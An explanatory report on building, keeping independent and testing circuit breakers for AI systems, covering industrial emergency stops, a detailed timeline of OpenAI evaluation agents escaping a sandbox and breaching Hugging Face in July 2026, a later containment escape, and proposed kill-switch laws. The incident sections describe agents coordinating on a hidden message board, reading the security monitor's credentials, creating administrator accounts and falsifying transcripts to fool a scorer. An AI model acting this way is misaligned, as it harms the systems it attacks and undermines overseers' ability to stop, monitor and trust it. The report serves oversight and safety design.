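# Circuit breakers for high-risk AI systems: how to design them, keep them independent and test them before deployment

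## What a circuit breaker for an AI system is

A circuit breaker for an AI system is a mechanism that halts or restricts the system while it is running, usually automatically, when a preset condition is met. The name comes from the household device that cuts off an electric current strong enough to overheat the wiring, without anyone having to notice the fault or decide what to do. An AI version might monitor the network traffic of a program that works on a company's files, and disconnect the program if it contacts a machine that isn't on a permitted list.

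A kill switch is a stop that a person operates or an authority orders. It may use the same equipment as a circuit breaker, since either an automatic rule or an engineer can send the command that disconnects the program. "Emergency stop" is the older industrial term for much the same thing. The ISO standard *Safety of machinery* (2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, machinery or work in progress.

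Writers on AI use these words loosely. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treat "kill switch" and "emergency shutdown system" as one idea, covering anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event. A security vendor's glossary entry, PointGuard AI's *Kill Switch (AI)*, counts automatic circuit breakers as one sort of kill switch. For anyone who has to build the thing, the difference between the automatic and the manual version is worth keeping. A person needs time to look, understand and act, and may not act at all. An automatic rule is as fast as its sensors, but it operates on whatever matches the condition, dangerous or not. ("Circuit breakers" is also the name of a 2024 training technique that interrupts harmful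 outputs inside a model, which is a different subject.)

Both versions are backstops. ISO calls the emergency stop a complementary measure and forbids using it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. Likewise, an AI circuit breaker is for when the ordinary safeguards, such as training, filters and narrow permissions, have already failed.

### Sensing, deciding and stopping

Refineries and chemical plants have long had automatic breakers, which engineers there call safety instrumented systems. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes the industry's standard definition, which lists three parts: sensors, logic solvers and final elements. For example, a gauge reads the pressure in a vessel, a controller compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes if the pressure is too high. ISO divides emergency stop equipment in nearly the same way, into input, processing and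 output. This division also fits AI systems fairly well.

| | What senses the danger | What decides | What stops the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on a factory machine | A person nearby | The same person, by pressing the button | Switches that cut the motor's power, and a brake |
| Safety system in a process plant | Pressure, temperature or gas sensors | A controller with preset limits | Shutdown valves |
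| Circuit breaker for an AI agent | A monitor on its network traffic or commands | A rule with preset limits | A firewall, or the service that revokes its passwords and keys |
| Kill switch for an AI agent | Alerts, logs or a complaint from outside | An engineer on duty, an executive or an official | The same equipment, or the power supply |

A breaker works only if all three parts work, and the part that fails is often not the one that attracts attention. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, describes a man who fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them, before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The riders had seen the danger and had the means of stopping the escalator within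 reach, but none of them decided to use it.

The three parts also include more than they appear to. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, counts everything a safety function needs as part of the safety system, including utilities. On that reading, an AI circuit breaker includes the power supply for its monitor, the network that carries the stop command and the login page engineers use to reach the controls, because they can't use the kill switch when that page is down.

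### The vocabulary, on a factory machine

In one type of grinding machine, a motor turns an abrasive wheel, and an electromagnet called a magnetic chuck holds a piece of steel in place beneath it. A red button sits within the operator's reach.

A *demand* is an occasion that calls for the emergency stop, such as an operator's sleeve catching in a machine. Months may pass without one, and in that time a broken stop button looks the same as a working one. This is a large part of why safety engineers deliberately test stops.

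When the operator presses the button, the stop operates, or *trips*. A trip that no danger called for, such as one caused by someone leaning on the button, is a *false trip*. False trips spoil work and waste time, and they can also injure people. An abrupt emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off their feet. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority did not publicize its escalator stop buttons for years because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Making the stop harder to trip falsely had also made it harder to trip in an emergency, and designers of AI breakers face the same tradeoff whenever they set a threshold.

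The *safe state* is the condition in which the stop should leave the machine and everything that depends on it. For the grinder, that means the wheel is at rest and the steel is still held. ISO points out that equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop. A chuck that lost power would release the steel while the wheel was still turning. The problem is worse in a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the process was controlling. Shutting down an AI system can also interrupt a task that has to continue. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives driving as an example of a task that another system must take over after a shutdown.

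A *fail-safe* system stops when it loses power, signal or staff response. On the grinder, the stop button sits in a loop of wire that carries current during normal operation. Pressing the button or cutting the wire breaks the loop and stops the machine. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, proposes a similar design for AI, in which each data-centre chip would stop operating unless it received a message every minute or so. Engineers call such a regular signal a heartbeat. Hall gives no example of anyone having built Nitzberg's design.

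Under the ISO standard, a stop on a factory machine stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself start the machine. Servers, by contrast, commonly run a supervisor program that restarts any program that has stopped, on the assumption that it crashed. An operator who shuts down a misbehaving agent may therefore find it running again seconds later.

### What is running when a model is "on"

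A factory's emergency stop can be, in Nitzberg's words, "one big switch". AI has no equivalent, and looking at what is running shows why.

The central part of an AI system is the model, which is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training produces the weights. The file does nothing by itself, but anyone who has it can copy it. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto *servers*, mostly racks of specialised chips in data centres, which take in text or other data and compute a response. This computation is called *inference*. A popular model runs on many servers at once, for many customers.

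A model on its own only produces output. Song and colleagues distinguish the model from the AI *system*, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter, and from the AI *agent*, which plans, takes many steps towards a goal and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A model becomes an agent mostly through ordinary software built around it. In Perez's example, a model asked to send an email outputs a request to send it, and a separate program that holds the email account must carry out the request. That program has *tools* (a web browser, a command line, a payment service) and *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. It carries out each request, reports the result to the model and receives the next request, in a loop that may run for hours.

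Each of these pieces has an off switch of sorts, and each switch leaves something running:

- Deleting the weights on one server leaves every other copy intact.
- Shutting down the inference servers leaves the agents without further instructions, but it also cuts off every other customer, and commands that the agents have already issued carry on.
- Killing the agent's program ends that one agent and leaves the model serving others, along with any tasks the agent had scheduled elsewhere.
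- Revoking the credentials locks the agent out of its accounts and leaves it running.

Stopping an agent may not undo actions it has already taken. If it has sent a payment instruction to another system, for example, stopping it may not cancel the payment, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* notes. The same article reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, because ending an agent's processes may not be enough. Scale also makes shutdown harder. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points to infrastructure spread over many data centres, with backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

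Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since a company that controls the servers can cut their power or unplug a cable. He thinks a worldwide cutoff is almost impossible. Perez adds that the program around the model is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model outputs. This holds only while the agent can't reach those measures, and a capable agent may try to. Still, the problem is tractable for a builder who knows where every piece of the system runs and can reach each one. Most of the hard cases begin when someone doesn't know where all the pieces are running.

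### Degrees of stopping, and who can do it

A breaker also need not choose between everything and nothing. A bill before the US Congress speaks of throttling, suspending or shutting down an AI system, and practice adds a fourth option, disabling one capability. In rising order of severity:

- *Throttling* slows the system down, for instance by capping how many requests it may make in a minute.
- *Disabling a capability* takes away one tool or type of use, such as internet access, and leaves the rest working.
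- *Suspending* pauses the system in a form that allows it to resume.
- *Shutting down* ends the operation altogether.

Without the options in the middle of this range, a developer may have to withdraw a system completely when a narrower restriction would be enough. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality and so withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier, a filter that recognises particular kinds of request, to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order. Milder options also make companies more likely to act, because throttling an agent for ten minutes does far less harm to their business than shutting it down. Vermeer worries that companies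 have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses them money and ground to competitors.

This flexibility has a drawback. ISO requires that a person deciding whether to press an emergency stop should not have to consider the consequences, but choosing among four options forces them to. The solution is to write down beforehand which condition triggers which action, and to make the severe action the default when the situation is unclear. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, makes a similar point to Hall, saying that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of operating such a system.

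Who carries out the action depends on where it takes place. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a set of *intervention levels*, from hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. They call the levels a rough map and do not claim that they match the layers of the technology neatly. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, who have technical control of the switch there and can execute a shutdown order. An owner may well be someone other than the AI's developer. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. On the network, an owner can block a single address or cut the connections among many. In the infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Broader actions cut off service to more bystanders.

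Which of these to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address or restricting access to the service could be enough. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions at once, and their owners would have to coordinate. Anyone ordering a stop needs to know where the incident originates, which action would end it with the least disruption, who owns that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. They should plan how to answer these questions before an emergency.

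Perez makes the same division from a legal perspective. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system. A developer that rents its servers and sells its model to other firms may be able to stop only one of those parts. In that case, its breaker consists partly of engineering and partly of agreements that the other parties will respond when it asks them to stop theirs.

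### What "pre-deployment" means

A pre-deployment circuit breaker is one that the developer has installed and shown to work before deployment, the release of the AI system to its users. The buyer of a grinding machine likewise expects its emergency stop button to work on the day of delivery.

An AI system needs a working breaker before release, because a model in training or under test already runs on real servers, often with real tools and sometimes with a route to the internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in which OpenAI had deliberately reduced safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities often require such reductions, so safety depends more on the breaker during these tests than it would after release. Development itself may also need to be stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous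 AI Activities* (2025) proposes measurable capability levels, such as an ability to replicate autonomously, that would trigger responses including a halt to development.

The breaker has to work before the first training or test run that could do serious harm, and the developer has to prove that it works again before release, because release can change who controls the system. In the laboratory, one company may control everything from the chips to the agent's passwords. After release, the agent may run on a customer's computers with the customer's credentials, while the model runs in a cloud provider's data centre. A stop that one team could once carry out alone may then depend on three organisations.

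## How OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had to stop them manually and piecemeal, without the company-wide stopping tools it has since begun to build. The first security alert came on June 27, and as late as July 29, staff found a copy of the models that still had to be shut down. How OpenAI spent those weeks is the useful part for anyone designing a circuit breaker.

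The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a *sandbox*, a computing environment with controls meant to keep an agent off the internet and out of other systems. OpenAI had left off safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

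The dates in the table below are from OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), with times in UTC. The right-hand column is our judgement, not OpenAI's, of whether sensing, deciding or stopping was the weak part at each step.

| Date | What happened | Weak part |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Deciding: the leaders who later handle the July 5 incident are unaware of the board |
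| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required | Deciding |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocks out a shared internal service. Responders find that agents have taken it over, revoke their credentials and rebuild it | Sensing (an outage raised the alarm) and deciding (the response covers the service but not the agents) |
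| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume | Deciding |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Sensing: OpenAI lists no alert |
| July 19, 12:03 | The monitoring tool flags unusual activity by internal accounts | Sensing: the alert is right but six days late |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs | Deciding: five and a half hours have passed |
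| July 20 | OpenAI blocks all new ExploitGym runs, restricts the research network and connects the activity to Hugging Face | Stopping: effective, but in stages |
| July 23 | Staff report that everything running on the research model's family is shut down. OpenAI locks down the weights | Stopping |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | Stopping |
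| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint from the same family | Stopping: the list of what was running was incomplete |

### Warnings that led to no stop

On June 27, the monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to the right evaluation. The on-call staff let the run continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts. OpenAI doesn't say why they advised this. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was going well, since a test of hacking ability should produce traffic that looks like hacking. A breaker for such a test needs a rule, written beforehand, that defines what counts as dangerous even during the test. Contact with anything outside the sandbox would be an obvious candidate.

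The late-May sighting is harder to classify. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", and adds that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or what it meant. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that staff saw the agents communicating on several occasions and chose neither to halt the work nor to tell anyone senior. OpenAI's wording supports a decision of that kind only for June 27. For May, it describes an observation that never reached the people who needed it. A stricter rule about when to stop would correct a bad judgement, but getting observations to the right people takes a reporting route that everyone who works with the agents knows and uses.

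An outage alerted responders on July 5. The agents had overloaded a shared service that supplied them with software packages, and it became unavailable late on July 4. While restoring it, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control. They handled this quickly, as a case of compromised software. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, brought up a rebuilt version early on July 6 and reported the flaw to the vendor the same day. The evaluations resumed on July 7.

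But nobody had dealt with the agents, and they were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, within two days of the rebuild. The research model had also been trained during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet access existed, and OpenAI found that such behaviour had sometimes earned reward in training. Rebuilding a server could not undo the effects of that training. If responders had asked what the safe state was for the whole system, they would have had to consider the model as well as the service, including whether to run the model at all.

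### How the break-in ended

OpenAI's chronology lists no action by its responders between the July 6 rebuild and the July 19 alert. The break-in at Hugging Face happened entirely within that period. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. The next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its data.

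OpenAI had monitoring systems that might have caught this. They read a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that it writes out before acting, and OpenAI used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not use them on these evaluations, so it monitored its most dangerous workload less than it monitored most of its coding agents.

The best evidence of how the attack ended comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts and messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that a large share of the agents' runs cut off early on July 12, in two batches that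 had started at different times, and that traffic on the message board fell away towards the end of July 13. They do not know why the runs cut off, but the cause could have been a time limit or a routine fault. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped the attack because they had recognised it as one.

According to the same investigation, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Picking out those 700 one at a time would have been slow, and others could have joined in the meantime, whereas halting the whole evaluation would have taken a single decision.

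### Five and a half hours on July 19

By July 19, agents were moving through OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. OpenAI does not break down the interval, so it's unclear how much of it responders spent investigating, deciding what to do, or finding a way to stop the runs.

By OpenAI's chronology, at 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. A circuit breaker isn't fully independent if an agent can access its sensor. About an hour later the agents controlled the underlying machine, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. Most of this would not have happened if the alert at 12:03 had led to a stop within an hour.

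Responders also had to clean up what the agents left behind. During the first hours of July 20, they terminated six software containers that the models had started, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The account from 16:48 lasted until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first runs stopped. While such an account exists, any agent that is still running and can find its password can use it. A stop procedure therefore also needs to list what to remove after the agents have halted.

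A target of an hour seems realistic. OpenAI describes a separate incident on July 28, when security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of an OpenAI model. The institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That incident was much smaller than the one at OpenAI, so the comparison is loose.

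### The checkpoint of July 29

OpenAI stopped the agents first by evaluation, blocking ExploitGym, and then by model. Each step stopped activity that the other would have missed. Some of the agents active on July 19 ran on a different internal model, from the family of OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, so stopping only the model behind the Hugging Face attack would have left them running. Blocking ExploitGym did not stop the research model's other work, which OpenAI needed several more days to shut down.

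On July 23, staff reported that every workload of the model family had been shut down. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model. Either something was still running after July 23, or the later order covered work that the earlier shutdown had not, such as work on derivative models. On July 29, someone found that another *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, was still serving a small amount of traffic.

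OpenAI does not link this checkpoint to any harm. It matters because, four days after what looked like a complete stop, OpenAI still lacked a complete list of where its most worrying model was running, despite having every reason to be thorough. Low traffic probably helps to explain why, since a search that starts from heavy use finds the busy copies first. But a rarely used copy is as capable on each request as a busy one.

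To prevent this, a developer can keep a register of every checkpoint and every server that has loaded one, and regularly check it against the servers to keep it accurate. Alternatively, the developer can configure its servers to run only weights on an approved list, so that removing one entry stops every copy, including forgotten ones. OpenAI's block on ExploitGym somewhat resembled the second method. No new runs could start after July 20, so responders did not have to search for them.

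### The new monitoring chain

OpenAI published its changes in two batches, on August 18 and August 26. The first, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a chain that runs from the model's internal activity to a person with the authority to stop it:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or fragment of a word that a model generates at each step. They have to be cheap, because they run all the time.
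2. When a classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power. They go through the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. If the concern survives, the system alerts staff. OpenAI aims to do this within 30 minutes of the concerning activity surfacing in its monitoring.
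4. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step reverses the burden of proof, so that a run continues only if somebody shows that it doesn't need to stop, whereas on June 27 it continued by default. The new rule would have led to a pause that day if the system had put the alert in its most serious class, because the responders had traced the alert to real activity by agents and could hardly have called it a false alarm. The rule will also cause more false trips, because some harmless alerts will be impossible to clear in half an hour, and each of those will interrupt a training run or an evaluation.

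The rule still relies on people. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a run as stopping if staff cannot clear the flag in time, which makes the pause sound automatic. But OpenAI told reporters that the teams pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In both of its August posts, OpenAI says the teams are "expected" to pause the run, which they might not do, for example in the middle of the night.

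If staff and software meet both half-hour targets exactly, an hour passes between the activity surfacing and the start of the pause, in addition to the time the classifiers take to notice the activity and the time needed to carry out the pause. An hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the agents' progress from running their first commands on a Hugging Face server to controlling several clusters of machines, which took almost 13 hours. But on July 11, the agents shared working Hugging Face credentials with one another only 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data. The section after next uses such intervals to set a time budget.

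OpenAI has widened its monitoring requirement to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use of the model with tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though OpenAI says the figure varies a lot between workloads. According to The Next Web, the company won't pass the cost of monitoring on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors.

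Much of the chain depends on the model's written reasoning, which is not fully reliable. Fortune cites research, including some from Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged the risk and said that the company designs its training to keep models from learning to hide their intentions. The record itself can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had put considerable effort into falsifying their own transcripts to fool the evaluation's automatic scorer. The agents succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors read. These accounts may both be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators had, and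 a builder should make sure that the monitors have such a separate record.

### Tools for the stop itself

Better monitoring would not have found the checkpoint of July 29. To address this, OpenAI announced shutdown tools, which were still in development on August 26. One would let responders identify and halt evaluations across the company by workload, agent type or evaluation. At least for evaluations, a command would then replace the improvised search of late July. As a fail-safe, a second tool would terminate an evaluation if the people paged did not respond within a short time. OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, published in September, still describes this as a goal.

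OpenAI is also deciding who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The restart deserves as much attention as the stop. The evaluations resumed on July 7, two days after responders discovered a serious compromise, and the people in charge did not know about the message board. If restarting had required someone to explain what the agents had been doing, as well as which flaw they had used, the second half of July might have gone differently.

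### Would it have worked in July?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves somewhat less weight because it comes from the company's own retrospective tests, which used monitors that OpenAI had specifically improved, with hindsight, at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident. OpenAI does not make clear how far the deployed version shares those improvements. A monitor that does well on an incident its makers have spent weeks studying may also do worse on a new one. The claim comes without a false-alarm rate, so the early warning could simply reflect a monitor that pages people very often.

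No one outside OpenAI has checked it either. The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remediation, and Wijk and colleagues did not see the company's report before publication.

Even if the claim is right, OpenAI already had more than a day's notice. Alerts came on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and on July 5, six days before it. Both concerned earlier misbehaviour by agents in the same environment, and neither led to a lasting stop. The 30-minute rule therefore probably matters more than the classifiers, because it addresses the step that failed in June. The rule's value depends on whether staff follow it under pressure, and a test on old transcripts can't measure that.

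### The stop of September 20

On September 20, within a month of the new arrangements, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had intended it to have no access to the live internet. OpenAI said the incident was much less severe than some earlier ones, but was the first since it had tightened security after the Hugging Face incident.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run but didn't. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which carries the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's incident report, adds that this failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all.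 Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

So by September OpenAI had some form of automatic stop, at least for this run, and it failed when needed. One failure isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail, but the confusion is more informative. Staff who expect a machine to act may take its inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. In that case a broken automatic stop is worse than none, because it delays people who would otherwise have stepped in. A breaker should therefore report whether it has tripped, and a person should have orders to stop the run by hand if confirmation doesn't arrive within a minute or two.

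Neither account mentions whether the 30-minute rule applied to this alert. If it did, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. If it did not, OpenAI did not count an agent reaching the live internet from a closed environment among its most serious alerts, which would be strange two months after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It also abandoned training of the model involved. Business Standard lists several repairs, including blocks at two independent layers of the network, tighter filtering, more detection and faster security testing, but none to the automatic stop. Before the incident, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case (its documented argument that the run was safe enough to proceed) that the model could not reach the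 live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect it, but neither assumption covered what would happen after detection.

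## What laws and official guidance require

No federal rule covered automatic stops for AI systems when OpenAI's failed on September 20, 2026. In July, Rep. Ted Lieu's office had pointed out in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) that developers of the most powerful models had no federal obligation to keep a working means of intervening.

Four bills in Congress bear on AI circuit breakers: the AI Kill Switch Act, the AI Emergency Button Act, the FRONTIER Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The European Union's AI Act is already law and calls for a "stop" button in some AI systems, but the EU has postponed that requirement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and China's cybersecurity standards committee have issued non-binding guidance.

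| Text | Who is covered | What must be stoppable | Must the breaker be independent? | Must it be tested before deployment? | Who may order its use | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Companies earning $500 million a year from a model that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Inference, user access, single accounts, the whole system | No rule | No rule | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | Bill, in a House committee |
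| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | Sellers of advanced AI models | The model | None in the Senate sponsor's summary | None in the Senate sponsor's summary | The company | Bills in both chambers; one senator blocked a fast track |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | AI developers, according to revenue and resources | AI development, if ordered | Independent assessors, which is a different thing | Outside assessment of the company's practices | The Secretary of Commerce | Bill, under revision |
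| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Organisations with AI agents on their networks | The agents' access | Left to future standards | Left to future standards | The organisation | Bill |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Makers of "high-risk" AI systems | The system, ending in a safe state | No rule | Yes, as part of testing the whole system | The people assigned to oversee it | Law; duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |
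| NCSC guidance (UK) | Organisations that run AI agents | Network access, and agents' links to their models | No duty | No duty | The organisation | Advice, August 2026 |
| Emergency-response guidance (China) | Providers of generative AI services | No duty | No duty | No duty | The provider; regulators under separate rules | Advice |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deserves the closest reading, because it deals with almost nothing but shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9917. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write a rule that requires each covered company to keep the technical capability to do four things:

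- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it's unclear what the last item adds to the first. It could mean stopping training as well, or searching for forgotten copies like the checkpoint that OpenAI found on July 29. The Secretary would have to settle this in the rule.

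Under the bill as introduced, the Secretary only has to *consider* requiring milder measures, such as throttling a system or disabling individual capabilities. These measures belong to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which ranges from throttling to full shutdown and includes moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The Secretary must weigh the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Most accounts of the bill make the milder measures sound more certain. Lieu's office lists throttling among the abilities that companies would have to keep, and Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* adds disabling individual capabilities.

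**Who is covered.** The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. TechTarget expects the revenue threshold to limit the bill to major developers and system builders.

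If the revenue condition requires a single model to have earned the $500 million in the previous year, the bill would not cover a new model in its first months, when its developer knows least about how it behaves in use. Counting revenue from a whole product line would close this gap. The Secretary would update the definitions every year, considering factors that include how companies release their weights. The release method matters because developers cannot stop inference on copies that other people have downloaded.

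**What allows an order.** The Secretary may issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
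- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include altering its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the action ordered must be proportionate. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. An emergency stop that wiped the servers would therefore put the company in breach. The only deadline for all of this is "as soon as practicable".

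After the company confirms that it has complied, the Secretary must verify this through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is the only time the bill requires an outsider to check that a stop worked, and it comes after the emergency has happened.

**Appeals and penalties.** A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. Fines could reach $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations. The larger fine would badly hurt a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, but would matter much less to one earning fifty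 times as much.

A separate clause excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for paperwork, but a broken shutdown command is also a technical defect. A company that never tests its breaker may not discover the defect, and so start the 30 days, until it needs to use the breaker.

### A capability without a standard

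The bill as introduced doesn't require independent infrastructure or periodic tests, and it doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop. A company could comply with a shutdown command that runs on servers and under accounts that its agents can reach. Rules in older fields go further. US reactor rules require diverse shutdown equipment, and European trading rules require stress tests. Of a breaker's three parts, the bill requires the mechanism that stops the system and gives the Secretary a role in the decision to stop it, but it doesn't require sensors. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates called kill switches in general "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring.

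Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to publish standards for shutting down AI systems, which could cover separate equipment and regular drills. But the standards would be voluntary, and they could come out three months after the rule they should inform.

The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, does not require testing before deployment for either the model or the breaker. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text from the advocacy group ControlAI, nevertheless lists such testing among the bill's requirements.

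### Would it have reached the July incident?

As introduced, Lieu's bill probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, although his office claims that it addresses the problems behind the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two obstacles to applying it.

One condition in the bill is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming is testing that deliberately tries to make a system fail.) OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production systems weren't part of one. OpenAI could reply that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" and that the attack grew out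 of an assigned test. It's hard to predict which side a court would favour.

The bill is also hard to apply because it covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI had never released the research model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so the bill might have applied to its smaller part in the attack. The agent that got onto the internet on September 20 was in a training run. That may not count as structured testing, but a model still in training isn't offered to anyone either.

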